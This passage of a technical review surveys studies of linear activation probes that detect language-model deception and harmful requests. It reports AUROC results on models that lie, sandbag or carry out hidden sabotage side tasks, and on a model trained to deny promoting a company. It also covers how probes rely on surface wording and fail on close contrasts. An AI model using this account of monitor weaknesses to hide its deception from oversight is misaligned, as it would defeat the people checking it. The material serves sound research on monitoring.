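The labels are a bigger concern. According to the summary, the prompt told the model to lie in the cases labelled deceptive, but the model answered correctly in 29 to 41% of them, and this did not affect the AUROC. If the probe scores these correct answers as highly as the false ones, it is mostly detecting the instruction to lie. The recovery to 0.98 would then show that a probe can detect that instruction in a new style, which is easier than detecting a lie the model chose to tell.

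### Cues that go with the truth

Style is only one possible cue. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built three tests in which a false answer has a property that usually goes with true ones:

- Compliance: the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.
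- Likelihood: a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, and the prompt contains several examples of them, so the model is more likely to give another wrong answer than a right one.
- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.

The researchers tested eight linear probes from earlier research, which differ mainly in their training data, and each failed at least one of three tests. These failures are the reversed wording gap from the example, with a different cue in each test. A ninth probe, which the researchers trained themselves, passed all three tests. Its training data included true answers that conflict with an instruction, so it had an advantage on the compliance test.

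Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than the wording of an instruction. Natarajan and colleagues identified groups of probes, and within one group, scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 even though the instructions were worded differently. Control probes formed a separate group. But following any of the deceptive instructions requires the model to depart from its usual honesty, so a probe that responded to compliance could produce the same pattern.

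Whether a high score is a mistake can also depend on how researchers define deception. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician, and counted the characters' false statements as lies because the model's default assistant persona would disagree with them. *Position* (2026) treats a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest within the role. It reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes often raised false alarms on such characters, as well as on sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers, and translations of somebody else's lie. Flagging a medieval character's false statement would therefore count as a correct detection in the first study but a false alarm in the second. Tightening clusters can't resolve this disagreement, because the developer has to decide before training which cluster the character's statements belong in.

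### When rewording changes the clusters themselves

A frozen probe can also fail on new wording because the new clusters are looser, even if its direction is right. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with over 2,000 probes on ten models. The researchers added typos to true and false statements, put them in Yoda's word order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a poorly chosen original direction couldn't explain a drop in performance.

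Performance still declined as the statements became less like ordinary text. On simple statements, the AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B's probes started at 0.96 or higher and fell steadily, and other models and datasets showed the same trend. The trend remained when the test included only questions the model could answer correctly.

Kumar's recovery on unseen styles may differ from this result because the probes had different tasks. Kumar's labels depend on an instruction in the prompt, which a model can represent clearly whatever the style. Haller and colleagues' labels depend on whether the statement is true. A model may not work that out from a garbled sentence, in which case it has no belief for a lie to contradict. Zolfaghari's paraphrases are more natural than typos or Yoda's word order, so looser clusters probably explain less of the drop in that study.

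A developer could refit the probe on labelled examples in the new wording to find out whether the failure comes from the probe's direction or from the activations.

### Attempts to tighten the clusters directly

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied how tightly a language model's honest and deceptive activations cluster and then tested frozen probes on new kinds of deception. The closest experiment concerns hallucination, where a model gives a false answer without necessarily knowing it is false.

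Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, left the model's weights unchanged and learned a single vector, which they added to every token's activation at one layer. They chose the vector so that truthful and hallucinated answers formed two compact clusters at the last layer. Adding the same vector everywhere doesn't change the distances between activations at the layer where it is added, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the shift can change how spread out the activations are there. A new answer's score depends on which cluster centre it is closer to.

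On Llama-3.1-8B, the method used 32 labelled answers to questions about common misconceptions, then added 128 unlabelled answers, which it labelled automatically. Its AUROC was 0.842, against 0.782 for an ordinary classifier trained on the unchanged activations with labels for the whole training set. On trivia questions, the gap was much smaller, at 0.840 against 0.837.

They also applied the vector and cluster centres from the misconception questions to the trivia questions without retraining. The AUROC was 0.798, slightly below the 0.840 they got by training on trivia. Tight clusters can therefore carry over to a new set of factual questions. But the experiment doesn't show that tightening caused the good transfer, because it didn't include an ordinary probe trained on one set and applied to the other without retraining. Both sets also ask the model factual questions, so the change is closer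 to a new topic than to a new kind of deception.

Other work is less directly relevant. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) pulls harmful and harmless prompts into different clusters, but it does so in a separate text encoder rather than in the activations of the model that answers them. Harun and colleagues controlled collapse directly and measured its effect on new classes, but they studied image networks.

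A similar experiment on deception would start with several copies of one language model, fine-tuned on the same honest and deceptive replies but with different strengths of a clustering loss. The honest and deceptive examples for each probe would have to come from the same copy, so that the probe couldn't separate them by traces of fine-tuning. Researchers would train a probe on each copy, freeze it, and test it on kinds of deception left out of the fine-tuning, with refitted probes for comparison. The test would also need some replies without the wording cue and some with the cue reversed, because otherwise better transfer could mean only that the old and new lies share wording.

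## Harmful intent: broad separation and close contrasts

Researchers also train linear probes to detect harmful requests. The same frozen probe can look almost perfect on one test set and nearly useless on another where the harmless requests share a topic with the harmful ones.

### Reading a request instead of a reply

A harmful-intent probe scores the user's request, usually before the model has written anything. Its training data might include a request for help spreading malware, labelled harmful, and a request for a recipe, labelled harmless. These labels don't depend on the model, whereas a deception probe's labels depend on what the model believes, because that probe scores the model's own honesty.

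This makes labels much easier to get, because people can usually label a request by reading it. It also lets a classifier detect harmful intent from the text alone. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.998 in tests reported in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). No classifier could detect false denials of knowledge from the replies alone, since a lie and an honest reply can be the same sentence.

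Success at detecting harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that probes can detect deception, because the probe may be responding to words in the request. A failure can be more informative if its cause could also affect deception probes, such as training data in which the topic predicts the label. The formula for a frozen probe's AUROC also applies to deception probes, since it doesn't depend on what the labels mean.

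### A direction from 200 requests

Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They come from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with three versions from each: a base model, a chat model, and a chat model that others had altered to stop it refusing requests. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

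Every AdvBench request ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction does, so a rule that checks only the last character separates the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before computing any activations, but less visible differences between the collections may have remained.

The difference-of-means direction had an average AUROC of 0.975 and detected 70.6% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. A version adjusted to rank more of the training examples correctly had an average AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7%. The two directions were 9 degrees apart on average, so a small change in direction can affect detection at a low false-alarm rate much more than it affects AUROC.

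The adjusted direction also worked on two collections of harmful requests that Llorente-Saguer left out of training. The table compares each collection with new Alpaca instructions.

| Harmful requests | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, new examples | 0.992 | 87% |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 60% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 65% |

AUROC barely falls on the new collections, but the share of missed requests roughly triples, from 13% to between 35% and 40%.

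Llorente-Saguer also used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes separated these from harmful requests slightly better than they separated ordinary instructions, with AUROCs of 0.979 for HarmBench and 0.975 for JailbreakBench, even though the alarming wording should make the task harder. This may be because XSTest is mostly questions, while the other collections are mostly instructions. If so, good results on XSTest don't show that a probe works without relying on alarming words.

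### Two directions that both work

On the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of turning a request into a single vector. Max pooling takes the largest value of each entry across the tokens of the request. Last-token pooling uses only the final token before the model's reply. The resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer (a plain cosine of 0.29).

Both directions worked on their own activations and on each other's. The max-pooling direction had an AUROC of 0.983 on last-token activations, compared with 0.991 for the last-token direction. The last-token direction transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.940 on max-pooled activations, compared with 0.990 for the max-pooling direction.

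As with the truth probes, the plain cosine is misleading. If the scores are roughly normal, these AUROCs allow a Mahalanobis cosine as high as 0.90 in one case and 0.67 in the other.

That explains how both directions can work but not why they differ, and Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two methods capture one feature or two. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) offers evidence for two. It compares activations at the end of the request with activations just before the reply, and tests whether each reflects the request itself or the model's upcoming refusal.

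Their test uses requests that one model refused and another answered. They measured how well a probe on each model's activations predicted that model's refusals. If the two probes gave every request the same score, their AUROCs would add up to exactly 1, because the models made opposite decisions on every request. Any excess over 1 shows that the probes' scores reflect their own models' decisions. The median excess was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

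Last-token pooling may therefore pick up mostly the plan to refuse, while max pooling picks up what the request contains. Chat models refuse most of the blatant requests in standard collections and answer the ordinary ones, so either signal can separate the classes. Two of Llorente-Saguer's results support this explanation:

- The altered models, which no longer refuse, had almost the same AUROC under max pooling as the chat models they came from.
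- Deleting the last-token direction and refitting changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 under max pooling, but lowered it by 0.19 to 0.40 under last-token pooling.

The match isn't exact, because Mishra and colleagues used the last token of the request rather than max pooling.

### The rotation in Gemma-3

Post-training can also change the direction. In three of the four model families, the base and chat models' directions were 17 to 39 degrees apart, and a probe fitted on the base model and then frozen lost at most 0.010 in AUROC on the chat model. In Gemma-3, the directions were 73 degrees apart. On its chat model, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.922 and a detection rate of 17.5% at 1% false alarms, compared with 0.979 and 75.1% for a refitted probe.

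The Gemma-3 chat model still separated harmful from harmless requests, but along a different direction. Ying and colleagues found something similar for truth and sycophancy probes in Llama models, although here only the model changed, not the kind of request. A developer who trains a model further should at least refit its probes, even if the old ones still have a fairly high AUROC.

### Harmful and harmless requests on one topic

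All of these tests compare harmful requests with harmless ones that are mostly about different subjects. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested nearly the same kind of probe on closer contrasts. For example, a harmful request might ask for help adapting malware to attack somebody, while the harmless request paired with it asks for help analysing the same malware during an authorized investigation.

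Schwarz used five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and again fitted a difference of means, with max pooling, to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. Schwarz set the threshold at the score that 95% of a second set of 100 AdvBench requests exceeded, then tested the frozen direction and threshold on 70 pairs. The broad test in the table compares other AdvBench requests with XSTest.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked |
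|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

At the same thresholds, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest. A developer who checked only XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms, yet the Llama probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. The drop in AUROC also appeared for every model in three further sets totaling 380 pairs.

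The probes contained some information about intent. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83 to 93% of the time, which is better than the AUROCs imply. To see how this can happen, suppose ordinary requests score 0, requests about malware score 6 and requests about medication score 2, and harmful intent adds 1 to any score. The harmful requests then score 7 and 3, and their harmless partners score 6 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but the harmless malware request outscores the harmful medication request, so the AUROC between harmful requests and their harmless partners is 0.75. The AUROC against ordinary requests is 1, and a threshold of 1 catches both harmful requests but also blocks both harmless partners.

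In this example, topic helps separate the classes in the broad data because harmful and ordinary requests have different topics. Both requests in a pair have the same topic, so there topic only adds to the spread within each class. Tight, well-separated clusters in the broad data are therefore weak evidence of how far apart the classes will be in the pairs. If Llama's scores are roughly normal, the gap between its classes along the probe direction fell from about 4.1 within-class standard deviations on the broad data to 0.75 on the pairs.

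A better threshold would help only partly. Schwarz kept the direction but chose the threshold using some of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, the average of the two error rates was still 23 to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

More flexible probes didn't solve the problem either. Schwarz fitted logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers to the same broad data. Logistic regression raised the AUROC on the pairs to between 0.80 and 0.89. But at their own frozen thresholds, these probes mostly replaced false alarms with misses. They blocked at most 21% of harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67% of harmful ones.

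### What labels on close pairs recover

For three of the models, Schwarz also trained probes on the pairs themselves. These probes had AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs, so the activations contained information that the frozen direction did not capture, as in Yoo and Skapars' test on sandbagging.

Labelled pairs help because topic no longer predicts the label. In the invented example, a probe trained on the pairs gains nothing by giving weight to malware, since half of the malware requests are harmless. Logistic regression can use other dimensions to cancel the variation in topic, just as it cancelled formality in the earlier example. Doing so on the broad data would have improved the fit very little.

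Without further training, the new probes trained on the 70 pairs also had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the further sets (120 and 217 pairs). A frozen probe can therefore handle close contrasts if it was trained on close contrasts. For deception, the equivalent training data would be lies paired with honest replies to the same temptation, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe gave high scores to honest replies in tempting situations.

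Part of the improvement may have other causes. The probes trained on pairs used the last token of the request instead of max pooling, often at a different layer, with each request in the model's chat format. Schwarz didn't vary these factors one at a time.

The pairs also contain surface cues. A classifier that uses only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.955 on held-out pairs after training on the others, and adding the activation probe's predictions to those of the text classifiers did not measurably improve performance. A language model drafted the requests, and although Schwarz reviewed them all, this process may have introduced phrasing that correlates with the label. In an automated check, another model agreed with 94% of the labels but judged only 72% of the pairs across all four sets to have the same form of request. The high refitted scores therefore show that the two sides of these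 pairs can be told apart, but they don't establish that the model represents harmful intent.

The frozen results are harder to attribute to words alone. Word and character classifiers trained on the broad data had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, compared with 0.701 to 0.860 for the activation probes.

A frozen probe can also separate these pairs without training on their labels. Schwarz fitted a form of linear discriminant analysis to about 3,000 other requests in 43 categories, and the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. With a threshold set on separate data, it caught 87 to 97% of harmful requests and blocked 13 to 26% of harmless ones. On the three further sets, it blocked only 5 to 14% of harmless requests but caught 56 to 91% of harmful ones. The training data, the pooling and the correction for within-class spread all changed at once, so it's unclear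 which helped most.

None of these experiments included a step to tighten the clusters. Tightening them with only AdvBench and Alpaca could merge malware analysis with malware attacks, as collapse merged false and honest denials in the earlier example.

### Trigger words and familiar phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tried to find out which surface cues probes use to detect harm. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the training collections. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually scored above 95%.

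They then had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, the probes classified only 8 to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two collections to change their structure, the probes classified 83 to 100% as harmless. The meaning was harmless both times, so the probes were relying on phrasing. The size of the effect is less certain, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded like the originals, and some of the results may be odd sentences unlike anything in the training data.

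The probes also raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of XSTest, which Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words such as "kill". Schwarz's probes raised almost none on the same set. The studies used different classifiers, pooling and thresholds, and nobody has shown which of these differences explains the gap. The conflicting results are another reason not to use XSTest to judge whether a probe detects intent.

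In Wang and colleagues' most dramatic results, probes trained on one collection of harmful requests flagged only 12 to 43% of AdvBench, and probes trained on another flagged at most 15%. These are detection rates at a fixed cutoff, so either a bad direction or a bad threshold could explain them. Llorente-Saguer's AUROCs of about 0.96 on new collections suggest that probes can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones when the collection changes, at least with different training data.

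When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes' errors therefore reflect what the probes learned more than any limit in the models' ability to recognize harmful requests.

An informal forum post by Maruyama and Pace suggests that differences in vocabulary alone can give a probe a high AUROC. They computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialization, when the model had learned almost nothing. Even a network with random weights gives different words different activations, so a probe can separate collections by their vocabulary. After a language model rewrote the test requests in new vocabulary, the early AUROCs fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

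The directions for the seven categories never merged into one. Those for violence and several kinds of crime stayed close together, while the one for privacy violations stayed furthest away. Some of this arrangement was visible at initialization, so shared vocabulary probably explains part of it.

Maruyama and Pace also found that within-class spread fell by several orders of magnitude during training, by nearly the same amount for harmful and harmless requests. The distance between the class means shrank for most of training too, but they didn't compute the ratio of spread to distance, so it is unclear whether CDNV improved. This is one exploratory study of one model. A direction for the truth of simple statements started at a much lower AUROC than the harm direction, which suggests that the early success on harm came from the datasets used rather than from probing in general.

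### Does a probe add anything to the model's own refusals?

Chat models already detect harm crudely, in that they refuse some requests, so a probe is useful as a safeguard mainly if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. Mishra and colleagues tested whether probes can do this on 15 chat models, using 38 kinds of probe that differed in method, training data and token position.

The test set has 2,248 requests reworded so that they superficially suggest the wrong label. One harmless example asks for synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. For a fair comparison, each probe's threshold was set so that the probe flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5% of them.

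At that rate, the median model refused 32% of the harmful requests. Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a request's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, caught 23% when it used the end of the request and 44% when it used the token just before the reply. The median improvement over refusal within a single model was 7.4 percentage points, less than the difference between the two medians.

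That gain seems to come from better measuring the model's decision to refuse. Every kind of probe that clearly beat refusal also followed its own model's decisions closely, with an excess of at least 0.25 on the disagreement test. Probes with an excess of 0.18 or less had a median gain of at most 3 points, and no probes had an excess between 0.18 and 0.25. Training on more harm labels made some probes worse. The gain of a linear probe applied just before the reply fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000, as the probe came to depend less on the refusal decision.

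Some of the apparent gain also comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for stock phrases, which misses refusals phrased differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. More accurate labels would raise the refusal rate that the probes have to beat.

Probes at the end of the request depended less on the refusal decision, but they did little better than classifiers that used only the text. With 2,000 training examples per class, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.794 for logistic regression on a general-purpose text embedding. The probe was clearly better only on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

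Hollinsworth and colleagues found something similar for deception. Asking a model whether it had been truthful worked about as well as their probe. In both cases, a probe needs to be compared with the model's own behaviour as well as with chance.

But the disagreement test would need the opposite interpretation for deception. Harm is a property of the request, so an ideal harm probe would give the same request the same score in every model, and the excess would be 0. If two models face the same temptation and only one lies, an ideal deception probe should give them different scores. An excess near 0 would suggest that the probe detects the temptation rather than the lie.

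## Restricting the probe's directions or widening its training data

A developer whose probe relies on surface cues has two options that don't require changing the model. The developer can limit the directions the probe may use, so that it can't give weight to the cues, or vary the training data until the cues stop predicting the label.

Restricting a probe's directions may require widening its training data too, as the earlier example with one number for deception and one for wording shows. There, the training gap was 1 on deception and 3 on wording, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A probe that used only the deception number was unaffected by changes in wording, but the developer has to find that direction first. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions, called components, in order of how much the data vary along them. In this example,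 the first component points along (1, 3), which mixes deception with wording, and the second points along (3, −1), where the classes have no gap, so restricting the probe to either one doesn't help.

Now suppose the training replies vary more in wording, so that the wording number has a standard deviation of 3 within each class. The first component then reflects almost only wording, and the second almost only deception. A probe restricted to the second component has an AUROC of only 0.70 in training. On a new kind of deception with a standard deviation of 1 on both numbers, it scores 0.76 if the wording gap vanishes and 0.81 if it reverses. Discriminant analysis, trained on the same varied data with both numbers available, scored 0.75 and 0.50 in those two cases.

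### Choosing among the components of role-play

Yoo and Skapars tested whether a probe could transfer well using only a small set of components from role-play activations. They rescaled the layer 15 activations so that each entry had the same variance, ran principal component analysis on the role-play replies, and kept the 100 components with the most variance.

Yoo and Skapars then ran a greedy search over the 100 components. They fitted a probe to the role-play replies using each component alone, and kept the component whose probe did best on labelled replies from the target set, such as sandbagging. They added more components one at a time in the same way, stopping when no addition raised the AUROC by more than 0.001. The search selected an average of 15 components for insider-trading reports, 8 for the manager's follow-up question and 14 for sandbagging. They measured the final AUROC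 on target replies that the search had not used.

The probe's weights come only from role-play, but each search used roughly 100 to 500 target labels to choose the components. So the search shows that a transferable set of components exists, but not that a developer could find it for a kind of deception nobody has labelled. A developer with that many labels could also refit the probe, and refitting works slightly better on sandbagging (0.869 against 0.832).

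To choose components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as a judge. For each component, they showed the judge the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The judge described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs. They then fitted a probe to the role-play replies using only those 19 components.

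| What the probe may use | Use of target labels | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the judge | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The judge closed 78% of the gap between the unrestricted probe and the greedy search on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. On the follow-up question, the unrestricted probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

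Simpler ways of choosing components did not work. Taking the same number of components with the most variance matched the greedy search only on the follow-up question and did much worse on the other two sets. The components with the most weight in an ordinary role-play probe transferred about as well as the full activations. Even the components with the most weight in a probe trained on the target set gave an AUROC below chance on sandbagging.

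A likely explanation for the last result is that a component can separate lies from honest replies in opposite directions in different datasets. Suppose lies score higher than honest replies on some component in role-play and lower in sandbagging. Both probes give the component a large weight because it separates the classes in both sets, but the weights have opposite signs. A probe that uses the role-play weights then ranks the sandbagging replies backwards. A useful component has to separate the classes in the same direction in both sets, and neither its variance nor the size of its weight shows whether it does.

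The judge could only estimate this from the examples. It rated one component 6 that contrasts denying or deflecting with giving specific details. This contrast seems more general than a topic, but it is still partly a matter of wording, and the judge noted that the component might pick up simple negation. The judge gave only a 3 to a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with project status, yet the greedy search chose that component for both insider-trading reports and sandbagging.

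These results all come from one small model and 231 role-play replies, only 59 of which are honest. Yoo and Skapars also chose layer 15 because it had transferred best in an analysis by Ying and colleagues that included the same insider-trading and sandbagging sets, so the choice may have drawn on some information about the targets.

### Directions from characters the model plays

Another way to restrict a probe is to take its directions from somewhere other than the deception dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist and a whistleblower. Each character answered the same ten questions, mostly about whether to disclose awkward facts at work, under two versions of its instructions. They averaged the layer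 14 activations over each character's replies to get one vector per character. Because every character answered the same questions, topic should contribute little to the differences between these vectors.

They used these vectors in two ways. First, they took the difference between the average deceptive vector and the average honest one as a probe direction, which requires no labelled lies. Second, they found the main components of the character vectors and fitted an ordinary probe to a labelled dataset using only the first three.

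Mahadik and Skapars tested both methods on two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. For most pairs of different datasets, the three-component probes transferred better than probes on the full activations, and the gains were largest where the full-activation probes did worst. The three-component probes sometimes did worse on new replies from the training dataset, possibly because the restriction removed cues that worked there. Neither method used labels from the target dataset. The sycophancy evidence is weak because the test sets had only 22 to 40 replies each.

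In November 2026, Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They added four characters who falsely deny knowing something and six honest counterparts, some who don't know and some who know and say so. The table compares the resulting persona direction with probes trained on one lie dataset and tested on the others, using each model's middle layer.

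| Model | Probes trained on one dataset | Persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.732 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.746 | 0.921 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.716 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.559 | 0.453 |

In this comparison, the training dataset determines only which end of the persona direction means "lie", so the method needs no labels from the target set. But the researchers designed the ten new characters after seeing the original direction fail on denials of knowledge, so that dataset does not test the method on an unforeseen kind of deception. The lead also depends on the layer. The persona direction beat the ordinary probes at all 16 layers tested on Llama, but at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen.

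Qwen's failure to stay in character doesn't explain why the persona direction transferred poorly. At first the model stayed fully in character in only 28% of its replies. Changing the prompt raised this to 69%, but the persona direction still transferred worse than ordinary probes.

Wider training data did about as well as the persona direction on Llama. Excluding denials of knowledge, the persona direction averaged 0.917 and the probe trained on all the other datasets averaged 0.915. A direction built from flatterers and critics, with no deceptive characters, did better than both, at 0.936. These directions may detect something broader than deception, perhaps a readiness to tell people what they want to hear.

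### Lies and honest denials in the same words

On Llama, the persona direction also scored 0.912 on the hardest dataset, denials of knowledge, but most of that score comes from wording. A direction built only from the ten new characters detected denials whether they were true or false. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and almost none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

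To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only lies and honest replies with identical wording. A direction that responds only to the words of the reply should score about 0.5 on these. As before, they used 1,000 random directions for comparison.

They then built a direction for a different property, whether the model knows the answer. A model that falsely says "I do not know" does know, so detecting knowledge might be enough to catch the lie. An AI assistant wrote 60 general questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private, unrecorded details of real places. The researchers paired each question with two versions of a denial, inserted as the model's reply, which gave 240 examples. The knowledge direction is the average activation after the answerable questions minus the average after the unanswerable ones. Both sets contain the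 same replies, so the wording of the replies can't separate them.

The table gives AUROCs on the identically worded replies, though for Gemma the replies share only their opening sentence. The last column is the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
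| Mistral | 494 / 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 / 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

With the wording fixed, the persona direction does no better than a random direction that scores well by chance. The original direction, without the ten new characters, did beat the limit on Mistral, at 0.784. The knowledge direction beats the limit clearly on Llama and Mistral and barely on Qwen. It fails on Gemma, though 34 lies are too few to be conclusive.

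The researchers used no labelled lies to find the knowledge direction, but they borrowed the benchmark's question format and denial sentence, so the direction isn't entirely independent of the benchmark. A version without that format kept its score on identical replies for Llama and Mistral but transferred worse to other datasets, much worse on Mistral.

Its success also has other possible explanations. A classifier that reads only the text can tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. The lies and honest denials in the benchmark also answer different questions, and the honest denials respond to questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, rather than questions nobody could answer. The standard probe's 0.779 on Llama's identical replies is also not reliably different from 0.793.

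Even a perfect measure of knowledge would detect only one kind of lie, because a model that knows the answer has the same knowledge whether it answers honestly or lies. On a separate set of Gemma's own lies, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.236.

### Few lies caught at strict thresholds

For each dataset, Al Zami and colleagues also set a cutoff that flagged 1% of the honest replies and counted how many lies each method caught. The last method in the table adds the persona and knowledge scores together.

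| Method | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 32% | 28% | 13% | 2% |
| Persona direction | 47% | 43% | 14% | 2% |
| Knowledge direction | 21% | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Persona plus knowledge | 38% | 30% | 23% | 3% |

Every method missed more than half the lies on every model. These figures overstate how well the methods would work on a new kind of deception, because setting the cutoffs required labelled honest replies from each target dataset, which a developer would not have.

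The restricted directions did less well in an outside test. The researchers applied their methods to eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, most of them written by models that others had fine-tuned to lie. The persona direction averaged 0.705 and the combined score 0.657, while the probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784. Including the models' written reasoning raised the persona direction's average to 0.799. The best competition entry, which had the suspect model judge its own transcript, averaged 0.868 on the same datasets.

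### Training data in which the cues cancel

Hollinsworth and colleagues took the other approach and widened the training data. About three-quarters of their transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question. For example, the model first gives a true or a false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No". The label depends on whether the final reply is a lie:

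| First answer | Final reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Lie |
| False | Yes | Lie |
| False | No | Honest |

If all four cases are equally common, neither the first answer nor the final word predicts the label on its own. A linear probe can't succeed by adding a feature for one to a feature for the other, because every such sum has an AUROC of 0.5. It can succeed only if the model already represents a combination of the two, something like "this reply is false".

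The researchers also removed other cues. They made the two labels equally common and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. Where they collected lies that a model had written, they added lies it had not written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

They then tested the probes on a very different task, in which an AI agent works through a long computing job and may have instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in the answer as "No" and then as "Yes", and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of such jobs. The strongest monitors that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976.

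The probes' training data included no labelled steps from these jobs, and the probes probably detected more than the instruction to sabotage. In the first collection, steps that an agent took before starting its side task counted as honest, even though its prompt already contained the instruction. Given the number of steps in each group, a detector that responded only to the instruction would have an AUROC of about 0.81 to 0.85 on the three largest agents.

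The researchers did use labels from the target in other ways. They set their 1% false-alarm thresholds using the honest steps in the test data, so the detection rates at those thresholds are optimistic. They also asked about "a hidden side task" in the second collection because vaguer questions caused false alarms in its long transcripts. A developer who didn't know what to look for might not think to ask about one.

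The follow-up question also makes the test easier because it gives the probe a more familiar kind of deception to detect. A false "No" about one's own conduct, unlike sabotage, looks a lot like most of the training data. A developer could use the same technique.

These results don't depend entirely on flexible probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also averaged the scores of six linear probes, each on a different layer, and this did nearly as well as their more complex probes except on the smallest models. In the first collection, the linear and complex probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on every other model except Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the two most flexible ones 0.98. On false answers by Chinese models to politically sensitive questions, all the probes scored at least 0.98 except on the smallest model.

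Another test suggests that the probes respond to more than a reply's words. The researchers trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so, while behaving normally towards free users. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the most flexible probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers, which were lies, and 2% of its denials to free users. The prompts for the two groups differed only in the line naming the customer type.

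### More data or more variety?

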